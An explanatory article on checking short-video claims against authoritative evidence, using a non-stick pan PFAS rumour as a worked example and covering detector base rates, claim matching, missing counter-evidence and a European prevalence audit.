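# Checking claims in short videos against authoritative evidence at scale

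## What checking a short video involves

On short-video platforms, a recommendation algorithm shows people a continuous stream of brief clips. TikTok is the best known of these platforms, and Douyin and Kuaishou are its counterparts in China. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (Li, Ai and Hassan, 2025) traces the format's dominance to the rise of TikTok from 2017 and to the rival products that followed, which were YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels in 2020 and Facebook Reels in 2021. People mostly scroll through these clips without looking for anything in particular, but many of the clips make factual claims about food, medicine, products or the news.

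Fact-checking a short video means working out what it claims, finding authoritative evidence, and judging whether that evidence settles the claim. This is harder when the video includes plausible proof, meaning material that seems to demonstrate a claim, whether or not it does. Examples include a cook's experiment at the kitchen counter, a document held up to the camera, and footage of water pouring down a street.

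Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation*, collected 200 videos from Douyin and Kuaishou to study rumours of this kind. One video includes the claim that non-stick pan coatings contain toxic substances that build up in the body. This claim is a useful worked example because it is partly true.

### Where the claim sits

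A claim can appear in the speech, the on-screen text, the footage, the caption or the identity of the account, and it is often spread across all of them.

On-screen text often leaves out part of what the speaker says, so a checker who reads only the screen will miss it. Huang and colleagues found that many videos had no subtitles, and that creators who added them often abbreviated words to get past platform censorship. The caption may be the only false part of a post, or the only part that states the claim outright. Li and colleagues use the term "false connection" for a title, thumbnail or description that misrepresents the video.

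The account that posts a video matters because viewers treat it as a sign that the content can be trusted. Douyin marks verified individuals in yellow, companies in blue, and government agencies, state-affiliated media and non-profit organisations in red. A red mark beside a health tip suggests that an institution endorses it, although nobody in the video has said so. Some creators also use the branding of a news outlet or a public figure, which Li and colleagues class as imposter content.

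Presenters often imply a claim without stating it. For example, a presenter might scrape a pan with a metal spatula, hold the dark flakes up to the light and say that families eat this every day. Viewers infer that the flakes are poisonous and stay in the body, but the presenter can later deny having said either. A checker has to decide which implied claim to test, and two careful checkers could choose differently.

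### Selecting posts and extracting claims

A fact-checking pipeline has five steps: selecting posts, extracting claims, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and acting on it. Researchers usually automate the middle three, but an organisation that checks videos professionally has to do all five.

A post is worth checking if it contains a factual claim that matters enough to verify. Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) built *MiniVer-V*, a benchmark of 195 short videos, and left out purely subjective claims and claims for which they could not reasonably expect to find evidence. "This pan is ugly" would be left out as subjective. The pan claim passes both tests, and it is relevant to what people buy and cook with. It may still go unchecked, since the volume and speed of online video far exceed what people can check by hand, as *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* (2026) notes. Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where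 volunteers answer messages sent in by the public, lists an Instagram reel from August 2025 warning that pans sold as "PFOA-free" may still hold related chemicals. The reel had 7,362 likes, but its entry shows only an automated comment from an AI model and no reply from a fact-checker.

Claim extraction turns the speech, text and images into a sentence that can be true or false. *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* uses the platform description as the starting context for the claim, while Chen and colleagues had a person watch each video and write the claim down, with the caption only as background. They also removed video titles from the evidence, because a title often paraphrased the claim and a system comparing the two would have been checking the claim against itself.

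The sentence extracted from the pan video, "Non-stick pan coatings contain toxic substances that build up in the body," is harder to check than it looks because nearly every term in it is imprecise.

Most non-stick coatings are made of polytetrafluoroethylene (PTFE), better known by the trade name Teflon. PTFE is a polymer, a very long molecule built from repeated small units. It belongs to the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of more than 10,000 chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers also use smaller PFAS as processing aids when they make PTFE, the best known being perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA). Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, explains in its introduction to chemicals in daily life, *《生活中的化學物質介紹》*, that these aids help the reaction run smoothly and leave some residue in the finished product.

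In the claim that non-stick pans contain toxic substances, "toxic substances" might mean the PTFE polymer, leftover PFOA, or PFAS as a family. "Contain" might mean any detectable trace or an amount that reaches the food. "Non-stick pans" might mean every pan with that label or only those with PTFE, and the pan might be new or twenty years old.

Loose wording like this led fact-checkers to rate a real post partly wrong. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【部分錯誤】網傳圖卡「不沾鍋真的有毒喔!美國緬因州全面禁止不沾鍋」?* (2021) examined a picture card claiming that the US state of Maine had banned all non-stick pans. Maine had actually passed a law that, from 2023, required review of products containing PFAS and banned PFAS in carpets and textiles. From 2030, the law would bar the sale of products containing PFAS. Experts the centre consulted said that only pans with a Teflon coating contain PFAS. The wording "Maine will phase out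 products made with PFAS, including Teflon pans" would have needed much less correction.

### Retrieving evidence

Internal evidence is the video's own frames, speech and on-screen text. External evidence is what a checker has to find elsewhere, such as documents, news reports or the original footage. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a video of a real flood whose claim gives the wrong city and year. The narration matches the footage, but nothing in the frames can establish where or when the flood happened, so a checker needs a report from the place and date in question. Chen and colleagues therefore judge first whether the claim fits the video and then whether it is true. *FactGuard* (2026), a detection system that can call on outside tools, includes a web-search module because picture and sound alone cannot resolve some claims.

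In the pan video, internal evidence can still show the brand, if the label is visible, and whether a demonstration tests what the presenter implies. Flakes on a spatula prove that the coating comes off, but they don't show its chemistry or what happens after someone swallows it.

Searching outside the video turns up relevant pages more readily than decisive ones. Chen and colleagues searched the web twice for each claim, once with the claim alone and once with words such as "fact check" added, and kept up to five results each time. They stress that a set of highly relevant items can still lack the one link that a verdict needs. For the pan claim, the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Authorized Uses of PFAS in Food Contact Applications* describes a potential safety concern with PFAS touching food. But the concern was with grease-proofing agents on paper packaging, whose smaller molecules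 could detach and pass into the food, and manufacturers have stopped selling those agents in the US for that use. A person or program that searched for "PFAS", "food" and "safety concern" could find this page and draw the wrong conclusion about pans from an authoritative source.

Authoritative evidence means a source with recognised standing on the particular question being checked. Huang and colleagues sort the evidence that professional fact-checkers used into academic papers, national standards, legal documents, and common knowledge, including Wikipedia. Official records, such as a regulator's authorisations and published assessments, should be a separate category. The pan claim needs several kinds of evidence because each settles a different part of it.

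**Research papers** show what someone measured, in which samples and when. Plastics Engineering (2025), a trade magazine, reports that a 2005 study found small amounts of PFOA in PTFE coatings, and that the FDA considered its migration into food negligible. The study is decent evidence about pans of that period. According to the magazine, follow-up studies in 2011 detected no PFOA, but the FDA did not publish the data. The 2011 finding is more reassuring but harder to use, because evidence grounding means tying a verdict to identified evidence that a reader can inspect, and nobody outside the agency can inspect unpublished measurements.

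National standards specify what manufacturers may use and within what limits. *National Food Safety Standards for Food Contact Materials* (DeMoss, 2025) gives an unofficial English translation of GB 4806.10-2025, China's standard for food-contact coatings, which took effect on 2 September 2026. Its entry for PTFE permits the polymer at operating temperatures up to 250 °C. It limits migration from the coating to 0.05 mg/kg of tetrafluoroethylene, the building block of PTFE, and 0.2 mg/kg of fluorine. The entry sets no limit for PFOA, but a separate document, GB 9685, covers additives, and a checker would have to open it next. The PTFE entry alone doesn't show whether China allows PFOA in pans or whether Chinese pans contain it.

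**Laws** establish what is forbidden, from what date, and with what exceptions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/784* (2020) restricted PFOA in the European Union from 4 July 2020 and allowed it as an unintentional trace only up to 0.025 mg/kg, or 25 parts per billion. The Chinese limits use the same unit but apply to what comes out of an article, while the EU limit applies to what the article contains.

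The regulation also shows how a genuine document can seem to prove a claim it doesn't support. A presenter could accurately quote a clause that allowed the use of PFOA in manufacturing PTFE until July 2023, but that clause covers PTFE for certain filter membranes, industrial heat exchangers and industrial sealants, not cookware. Two other provisions are more relevant to pans. The regulation excludes long-chain fluoropolymers from its definition of PFOA-related compounds, so restricting PFOA did not amount to restricting PTFE. It also lets people keep using articles that were already in use before July 2020, so someone may lawfully own a pan made under older rules. The Commission amended the PFOA entry again in July 2025, according to STC's *EU Approved Amendments to POPs Regulations Concerning PFOA* (2025), so a checker writing about today's pans should quote the amended text rather than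 the 2020 text, which is evidence of what applied then.

**Official records** show what an authority has decided or concluded. For example, the FDA has authorised PFAS in non-stick coatings on the condition that manufacturers show "a reasonable certainty of no harm" from the intended use. It says that manufacturers apply the coating at very high temperatures, which drives off virtually all the smaller PFAS molecules, and that studies show negligible migration into food. It also says that the human body does not absorb the large polymer molecules.

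Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) reaches much the same view in *No adverse health effects to be expected from cookware*, a set of questions and answers (current version dated 2 July 2025). It accepts that a coated pan may release very small amounts of substances left over from manufacture, but expects no harm from them when people use the pan properly. Particles from a scratched coating pass through the body unchanged. The BfR states that it has no experimental data of its own on how much of these substances moves from pan to food. Its assessment is an expert interpretation of other people's measurements, which is weaker evidence than a direct measurement but considerably stronger than a presenter's unsupported claim.

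Reputable sources can also seem to contradict each other. Academia Sinica warns that a pan can release residues if it is scratched or heated above 260 °C, which it gives as the heat the material tolerates. The Chinese standard sets 250 °C as the maximum for permitted use, and the BfR gives around 360 °C as the temperature at which PTFE decomposes and gives off hazardous gases. These temperatures differ because they measure different things. On scratches, the sources differ more in emphasis, since Academia Sinica is worried about leftover processing chemicals, while the BfR's reassurance about flakes concerns the polymer. A checker who quoted only one of these sources would make the evidence look simpler than it is.

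### Reaching a verdict

Chen and colleagues use three verdicts. A claim is supported when the available evidence substantiates it, refuted when the evidence contradicts it, and insufficient when the evidence is not enough for a confident decision. "Insufficient" describes the evidence and does not imply that the claim is probably false. Of their 195 videos, 59 (about 30 per cent) received that label.

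The pan claim earns all three, depending on how one reads it.

| Reading of the claim | What bears on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PTFE coatings belong to the PFAS family | BfR | Supported |
| PTFE itself builds up in the body when swallowed | FDA on absorption; BfR on swallowed particles | Refuted |
| PTFE coatings have contained traces of PFOA | The 2005 study that Plastics Engineering reports | Supported for pans of that period |
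| Ordinary cooking on a PTFE pan releases a harmful amount of PFAS | FDA and BfR assessments | Refuted on current assessments |
| The particular pan in the video contains PFOA | No brand, year of manufacture or laboratory test | Insufficient |

The "build up in the body" half of the claim also has some support. Loria (2022) notes in the *Consumer Reports* article *You Can't Always Trust Claims on 'Non-Toxic' Cookware* that many PFAS persist in the body for months or even years and that researchers have clearly linked PFOA to health risks. Because this is a magazine article, a checker would want to see the underlying toxicology studies. Even so, it would be wrong to answer the video with "PFAS do not accumulate." The mistake in the video is applying the concern about PFOA to PTFE, which makes up the coating.

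The original sentence specifies no substance, date, country or amount, so it can be read in more than one way. Most viewers will probably take it to mean that cooking on their pan is slowly poisoning them, which the regulators' assessments contradict. The literal claim is much harder to refute, because the BfR accepts that leftovers from manufacture may remain in the coating and associates some PFAS with health effects. A bare "false" would therefore overstate the evidence. If a checker has only three labels to choose from, the defensible course is to write out the reading first ("normal use of a modern PTFE pan exposes people to harmful amounts of PFAS") and label that "refuted".

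A legal limit cannot settle the last row of the table, because the EU figure establishes only how much PFOA a compliant pan may contain, and a pan in a video may be old, imported or non-compliant. Some laboratory reports would not settle it either. According to the FDA, a total fluorine test measures only fluorine and cannot distinguish PFAS from other substances that contain it. PTFE is a fluorine-based polymer, so a high fluorine reading for a PTFE pan does not show that the pan contains PFOA.

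### Acting on the verdict

The last step is deciding what to do about the post. A fact-checker can publish a correction, and a platform can label the post, show it to fewer people or remove it. The verdict alone is a poor guide to that choice. The presenter of the pan video, for example, may combine an exaggerated claim about accumulation with sound advice against heating an empty pan, and removing the video would remove both. A note that distinguishes PTFE from PFOA and repeats the warning about overheating would correct the error and preserve the advice.

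Any regulatory action cited in a label needs a date. The EU is considering a broad restriction on PFAS that could take PTFE pans off the market, and a presenter could offer the plan as proof that the pans are poisonous. BfR's *"Forever Chemicals" PFAS in the Frying Pan* (2026) explains that the plan is primarily about the environment, where these chemicals accumulate, and that people can go on using the pans they own. If the restriction passes, a correction saying "these pans are legal in the EU" will go out of date, even though the health assessment behind it stays the same. China has already replaced its 2016 coatings standard, so a label that cited it in August 2026, when it was still in force, would have been out of date within weeks.

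## The arithmetic and logic of checking at scale

Checking the pan video meant comparing one sentence with laws, standards and safety assessments. A platform can't do that for every upload, so it needs an automatic way to choose which videos people check. A detector that seems accurate on single videos can still be a poor way to choose them.

### Base rates

Suppose a platform runs a detector over one million videos, 1% of which are false. The detector catches 90% of the false videos and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 false videos and 49,500 of the 990,000 others, or 58,500 in total. Its precision, the share of flagged videos that are false, is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%.

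If 25% of the videos are false, the same detector flags 225,000 false videos and 37,500 others, so its precision is 86%. Precision rises, even though the detector hasn't changed, because there are more false videos to find and fewer others to flag by mistake.

To get the general formula, call the share of false videos p, the catch rate h and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N videos, the detector correctly flags h × p × N and wrongly flags f × (1 − p) × N. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

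precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The ratio of correct to wrong flags is easier to work with. It equals h/f multiplied by p/(1 − p), where h is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the prevalence of false videos. For this detector h/f is 18, so the ratio is 18 to 99 at 1% prevalence and 18 to 3 at 25%. Half of its flags are correct when about 5.3% of videos are false. To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence with the same catch rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of its current rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) puts prevalence at 11.2% on TikTok and 0.7% on LinkedIn, which would give this detector precisions of 69% and 11%.

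A precision figure from a test set can therefore mislead. If half the test videos were false, this detector would score 95%. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data, where official records showed which detections were real. Their detector scanned market prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements. On a calendar of Federal Reserve meetings, where every date had an announcement, all its detections were right. On a pool of business days where about one in ten had an announcement, only 18% were right, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts. The catch rate also fell, from 90% to about 66%, so a platform would need to measure h and f again on its own videos.

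The table converts the number of flagged videos into review time, assuming 30 minutes each. That figure is only illustrative, and checking a claim like the one about pans could take much longer.

| | 1% of videos false | 25% of videos false |
|---|---|---|
| Videos flagged | 58,500 | 262,500 |
| Flagged videos that are false | 9,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewer hours | 29,250 | 131,250 |
| Hours per false video found | 3.25 | 0.58 |

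When 1% of videos are false, reviewers spend 24,750 of their 29,250 hours on videos that aren't false. When 25% are false, they spend a much smaller share of their time that way, but the platform needs more than four times as many hours, so high precision doesn't make the queue manageable.

Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of false items when such items are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes did slightly worse. If three people are each right with probability q, their majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is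 lower than q whenever q is below one half. The 51.1% may not carry over to judging a video's evidence, which is a different task, but the effect does appear in work of this sort, such as a queue with 15% precision. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced the misses by making half of the practice items positive, even though positives stayed rare in the real work.

A platform can shorten the queue by flagging only the highest-scoring videos, but it then misses more misleading ones. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 84% of the posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful were harmful, but that Bluesky had caught only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. Those labels cover content such as nudity and self-harm, which moderators can judge without outside evidence. For hate speech, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate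 Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold that gave both high precision and a high catch rate. Offensive posts that merely resembled hate speech made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. A detector of misleading kitchen demonstrations would probably give high scores to honest ones in the same way.

If a second detector had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, running it on the flagged videos would cut the 58,500 flags to 10,575 and raise precision to 77%, while missing another 900 false videos. The gain is much smaller if both detectors mistake honest demonstrations for misleading ones.

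Another option is to start from a pool with more false claims. Vatndal and Setty (2025), in *ShortCheck*, built a filter that picks out TikTok videos worth checking before a person sees them. Public doubt is also a useful filter. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 48.6% of those false. In a pool with that share of false claims, the example detector would have a precision of about 94%. But the share depends on Grok's verdicts, and a second AI system agreed with Grok on only about four in five of the posts it could resolve. A pool of doubted posts also leaves out any falsehood that nobody questioned.

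### Matching a video to an earlier check

One check can cover many copies of a video if a system can recognise them. Finding the earlier check that applies to a new post is called claim matching. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) describes a WhatsApp number to which people sent suspicious messages during India's 2019 election. Software grouped the near-identical texts, and a journalist found 257 groups with a claim worth checking, which together accounted for 9,604 submissions. At 30 minutes per check, checking each group once would take about 129 hours, while checking every submission separately would take 4,802 hours.

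The benefit is much smaller for claims that few people send in. In *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021), the software produced 20,856 groups, of which only 559 held five or more messages. Fact-checking organisations also repeat each other's work. The dataset *FACTors* (2025) contains 7,327 fact-checks that cover just 2,977 claims, although software identified these overlaps and nobody checked them by hand.

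**Text matching** starts from the sentence that claim extraction produced, so any mistake in that sentence carries over. A model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The system finds the stored fact-checks with the closest embeddings, and a slower model may then reorder the best candidates. Simple text comparison would miss too many matches. In *That is a Known Lie* (2020), 48 of 100 sampled pairs of a claim and its fact-check were worded too differently for it to work. The WhatsApp researchers' system automatically groups only messages with a similarity above 0.95, and leaves less certain matches for fact-checkers to confirm.

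In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how well text matching survives users' edits to claims, scoring each model by how near the top it ranked the right fact-check. One model lost 35 points out of 100 when the claim was put in capitals, and another 27 when a "not" was added. A much larger model lost less than 3 points from any edit to the same claims, but on a second dataset it lost 13 when the researchers replaced every name. Rewriting claims into a standard form before matching helped, raising a small model's score on misspelt claims from 68 to 78. On unfamiliar claims from another source, the best system reached only 65.

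Some edits to a claim should change its verdict but not the fact-check it is matched to. The Taiwanese fact-check about Maine is relevant to both "Maine has banned all non-stick pans" and "Maine has not banned all non-stick pans", but it counts against only the first. A matcher that ignores the "not" still finds the right article, but a system that then copies the article's verdict gets the second claim wrong.

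**Image matching** relies on perceptual hashes, because an ordinary file hash changes completely after any edit. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains that a perceptual hash tests whether two items are "alike enough". Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values and summarises its broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits. Two pictures match if few of those bits differ. For video, a system can hash many frames and count how many match.

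**Sound matching** works similarly, using a fingerprint computed from the recording. Some fingerprints use the strongest peaks in the sound's frequencies, which remain detectable despite background noise.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested many of these methods. Compression did little harm. When a picture was cropped to 70% of its width and height, PDQ never found the original, while a learned model found it 98% of the time. When a video was shrunk into a small window over another picture, as in reaction videos, even the best method found the original in only 20% of cases. The audio fingerprint Chromaprint identified a recording from a five-second excerpt every time, but only 1% of the time after the pitch was raised by two semitones.

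If a library holds N items and each comparison has a probability m of matching by accident, a search for a video that isn't in the library returns N × m false matches on average. With ten million items and a probability of one in ten million, that is one false match per search. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that m would have to be no more than one in a billion to keep the chance of any false match below 1%. Their data could not test a rate that low.

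Even a correct match of the footage doesn't establish that the claim is the same. The best image models are useful because they tolerate edits, so they will also match a picture whose text someone has replaced. The pan video shows how different changes defeat different methods:

| Change to the pan video | What may still match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plays it in a small window and reacts to it | The original sound, if nobody talks over it | Image matching misses the copy |
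| Someone raises the pitch of the voice | The footage and the transcript | Sound matching misses the copy |
| A new caption blames one brand | The footage and the sound | The old check says nothing about that brand |
| A new voice-over gives accurate safety advice | The footage | The system attaches a "false" verdict to a sound video |

The library of checked claims may contain few of the original videos. Fact-checkers publish their results in a shared data format called ClaimReview, but *VeriTaS* (2026) found that only 13.3% of these records give the address of the original post. For the rest, a matcher has the text of the claim but may have no video to compare. According to TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*, technology alone can deal with some repeats of debunked content, while new, evolving or borderline claims go to fact-checkers. The risky step is deciding which group a video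 belongs to.

### When no document refutes the claim

A new claim has no earlier check to match, so an automated system usually looks for evidence that contradicts it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) argues that no such evidence exists for most real misinformation.

Any reference work that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language television network contradicts the false claim that it is an English-language one. By contrast, before fact-checkers took up the false claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine, nobody had a reason to publish a document stating that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

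This only works if the claim rested on that assumption. Glockner and colleagues call this condition the source guarantee. The checker must know that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's own reason for the claim. A person can establish this by reading the original post and tracing where the idea came from. A system that searches only by the claim's wording needs the squalene error to show that the claim is false, but it can't recognise that error as the claim's basis without first determining that the claim is false.

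To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues studied 100 claims that the American fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false or mostly false. They set aside 25 that a text-based system could not handle, such as those involving manipulated images. For the other 75, fact-checkers had used:

- direct counter-evidence in 20 cases
- the claimant's own source in 49 cases, either because it did not support the claim (35) or because it was not credible, such as satire (14)
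- the absence of any trusted support in 5 cases
- expert statements alone in 1 case.

The sample is small, and the researchers had to judge which strategy was the main one when a fact-check used more than one. The proportions are also hard to apply to short videos, because the researchers excluded the claims most like them. A video with plausible proof may be easier to check in one respect, since a document held up to the camera shows the checker what the presenter is relying on.

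Many older datasets contain leaked evidence, meaning material that existed only after someone had checked the claim, so good scores on them don't refute the argument. In MultiFC, a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, Glockner and colleagues detected leaks for 69.7% of the false claims. A model trained on this data scored 59 out of 100 on PolitiFact claims with leaks and 26 on those without. It makes sense to use a published fact-check when a claim is repeated, but a new claim doesn't have one yet.

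Some later work supplies the missing source. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tests AI models on misleading science claims by giving them each claim along with the study it cites. This approach suits posts that name their source, but it doesn't help when a presenter says only that "scientists have found" something.

Finding no support for a claim is evidence against it only to the extent that a search would have found support if the claim were true. Suppose a checker starts with a 50% probability that a claim is true and assumes that a search would never find support for a false claim. If the claim is that the EU banned PTFE pans last year, a search would find the law perhaps 99% of the time if the claim were true, so finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If the claim is that one factory sold a contaminated batch, a search might find a record only 10% of the time even if the claim were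 true. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to about 47%, and the right verdict is "insufficient".

AI systems can err both by relying on irrelevant evidence and by abstaining when relevant evidence is available. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers gave a group of models the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, along with eight pieces of evidence about other claims. One piece mentioned a prank website called React 365. Two models quoted it as a refutation, a third agreed, and the system returned "refuted". The same system abstained on the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, although three pieces of evidence put the share between 8.2% and 10.9%, because a rule required the claim to state a time period. *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a less strict safeguard for video, which first checks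 whether the claim and the footage could both be true, so that a detail missing from the footage does not count against the claim.

The detector in the base-rate example can't abstain. It sorts videos into false and everything else, but nearly a third of the claims Chen and colleagues collected had too little evidence to be judged true or false.

### Claims that spread before the evidence arrives

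Even when someone can refute a claim, the response often comes late. Shahi and Mejova (2025), in *Too Little, Too Late*, followed 500 tweets about the war in Ukraine that fact-checkers had identified as misinformation. More than a year after publication, 84% of them were still on the platform. When Twitter did remove a tweet, interest in it had usually faded, and action that late can do little about the first wave of sharing. A finished check can still help later, because a quarter of the misinformation was circulating more than three months after the original tweet, and matching can attach the check to new copies.

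On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write Community Notes, which appear under a post once enough other volunteers have rated them helpful. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before the ratings produced a verdict on it. *Better with Experience* (2026) found medians of about six to seven hours for each stage, with similar delays for posts containing video. Only 13% of the notes in that study received a verdict. Ordinary commenters are much quicker. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first comment correcting a misleading post with reasons or evidence came after a median of six minutes. Somebody often seems to know the answer early, but readers can't easily tell a correct comment from a confident wrong one.

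These figures all cover claims that someone could already check. For some new claims, the evidence doesn't exist yet. Regulators could answer the pan video because they had years of research on PTFE, but they might not be able to answer one about a coating that went on sale last month. During a flood, videos can spread before any official has confirmed which streets are under water. Glockner and colleagues point out that misinformation tends to appear when people want answers that credible sources can't yet give.

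TikTok may label a video "unverified" and keep it out of the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos, when fact-checkers can't settle a claim. It may also keep a video out of the feed while they are still assessing it. This slows the spread of a possible falsehood without calling it false, but it also holds back videos that aren't false, and how many depends on the base rate. If a platform did this to every flagged video in the 1% example, it would hold back 9,000 false videos and 49,500 that were not false.

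## Expert audits of what is on the platforms

The example detector had a precision of 15% or 86%, depending on what share of the videos were false. Researchers estimate the real share by asking experts to judge a sample of posts. The estimate depends so heavily on which posts are sampled and what counts as false that a single audit can support figures from 1% to 64%.

*Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) audits Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, carried it out with other fact-checkers and university researchers.

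### How the auditors chose the posts

The team first asked all six platforms for random samples of 200,000 posts per language, citing the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a route to public data. Only LinkedIn supplied them. For TikTok, the team searched for about 100 keywords per language through the platform's research interface and a tool that imitates an ordinary user's searches.

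The keywords covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Covid-19". The rest were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers tested these less neutral terms beforehand and dropped any whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. This selection is reasonable for finding false posts, but it probably makes them look more common than they are in ordinary discussion of the same topics.

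Across the six platforms, the team collected 3.3 million posts with about 18 billion views, mostly from October 2025. Many were about sport or celebrities, so the team used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove irrelevant posts from a random sample of 20,000 per platform and language. For TikTok, the model processed only transcripts, so it could have discarded videos whose claims appeared in the footage or on-screen text. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, which analyses the project's first round of data, prints the model's instructions, which included dropping posts that made no factual claim unless they contained conspiracy insinuations or incitement. This exception probably increased the share of posts that are troubling but contain nothing to check.

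The team drew 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. The results therefore describe what people watched, which can differ greatly from what people uploaded. If one false video has 900,000 views and nine accurate ones share 100,000, then 10% of the videos are false, but 90% of the views are of false content. For a detector that scans every upload, the relevant rate is 10%.

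### What the fact-checkers counted

In each country, one fact-checker labelled every post and a second independently labelled 100 posts per platform. They settled disagreements through discussion. They set aside posts that were irrelevant, deleted, in another language or impossible to classify, and the remaining posts fell under five labels. The TikTok shares below are rounded and calculated from Science Feedback's published ratios.

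| Label | What it covers | Share of relevant TikTok posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mis/disinformation | States or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm | 19% |
| Credible | Gives accurate information on an important matter | 24% |
| Unverifiable | Can't be judged either way, for example because it is opinion | 33% |
| Borderline | Feeds a misleading narrative without necessarily saying anything false | 20% |
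| Abusive | Contains hate speech, insults, spam or incitement, but no false claim | 5% |

The audit uses "mis/disinformation" for all false or misleading posts because a single post rarely reveals whether its author meant to deceive. If M, C and U are the numbers of posts labelled mis/disinformation, credible and unverifiable, then:

prevalence = M / (M + C + U)

TikTok's figure was 19 out of 76, or 25.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.6% to 27.5%. The other platforms' figures were lower, at 14.9% on Facebook, 12.3% on YouTube, 10.6% on X, 7.7% on Instagram and 1.0% on LinkedIn. LinkedIn supplied the random sample used for its figure, so sampling may explain some of the gap between it and TikTok.

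Health accounted for 42.8% of the false posts across all platforms, and for about half of those on TikTok. The most common narrative was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. Such claims are often suitable for evidence grounding because medical research and official guidance cover many of them.

The audit also covered the 50 most-viewed relevant accounts on each platform in each country. On TikTok, about 34% of them had shared at least two false or misleading posts. A platform could use an account's record to decide which new posts to check first, although two such posts are weak evidence about an account that publishes hundreds.

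### Borderline and unverifiable posts

The formula leaves out borderline and abusive posts and counts unverifiable posts as legitimate. Other choices give very different results for the same TikTok sample.

| What counts as a problem | What it is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | All five labels | 19% |
| False posts | False, credible and unverifiable posts | 25.0% |
| False and borderline posts | The same, plus borderline posts | 40.5% |
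| False, borderline and abusive posts | All five labels | 43.2% |
| False posts | False and credible posts only | 44% |
| False, borderline and abusive posts | The same, plus credible posts | 64% |

Science Feedback groups false, borderline and abusive posts as "problematic" and reports the 43.2% figure beside the 25.0%. The 25.0% is more useful for fact-checking, since an abusive post may contain no claim and a borderline one may contain no false sentence. Suppose the presenter of the pan video said only that the coating belongs to the PFAS family and that researchers have linked some PFAS to disease. Both statements are true, so a checker who went through them one by one would find nothing to correct, but viewers might still conclude that their pan is poisoning them. TikTok has about as many borderline posts as false ones, so a pipeline that checks only explicit statements would miss much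 of what misleads people.

The 44% figure is the share of false posts among those that fact-checkers could judge true or false. The share is 25.0% when the total also includes unverifiable posts, such as the opinions that viewers see on the same topics. "Unverifiable" is broader than the "insufficient" verdict that Chen and colleagues use, because no amount of evidence could verify an opinion about migration policy.

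Prevalence also depends on whether irrelevant posts are counted. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation* reports that TikTok's prevalence in the first round was 20.1% by the audit's formula but 11.2% of all the posts that fact-checkers had labelled. The example detector's precision of 69% on TikTok is based on the lower figure. With the higher one, it would be 82%.

### How far to trust the 25%

The two fact-checkers gave the same label to 85% of the posts they both judged, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

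kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Science Feedback doesn't report kappa, but it can be roughly estimated. If two people assigned the five labels at random in the proportions found on TikTok, they would agree about 25% of the time. With 85% observed agreement, kappa would be about 0.8, which is good for a task this subjective. The 85% covers only the five labels in the table, so it doesn't show how often the fact-checkers disagreed about whether a post was relevant.

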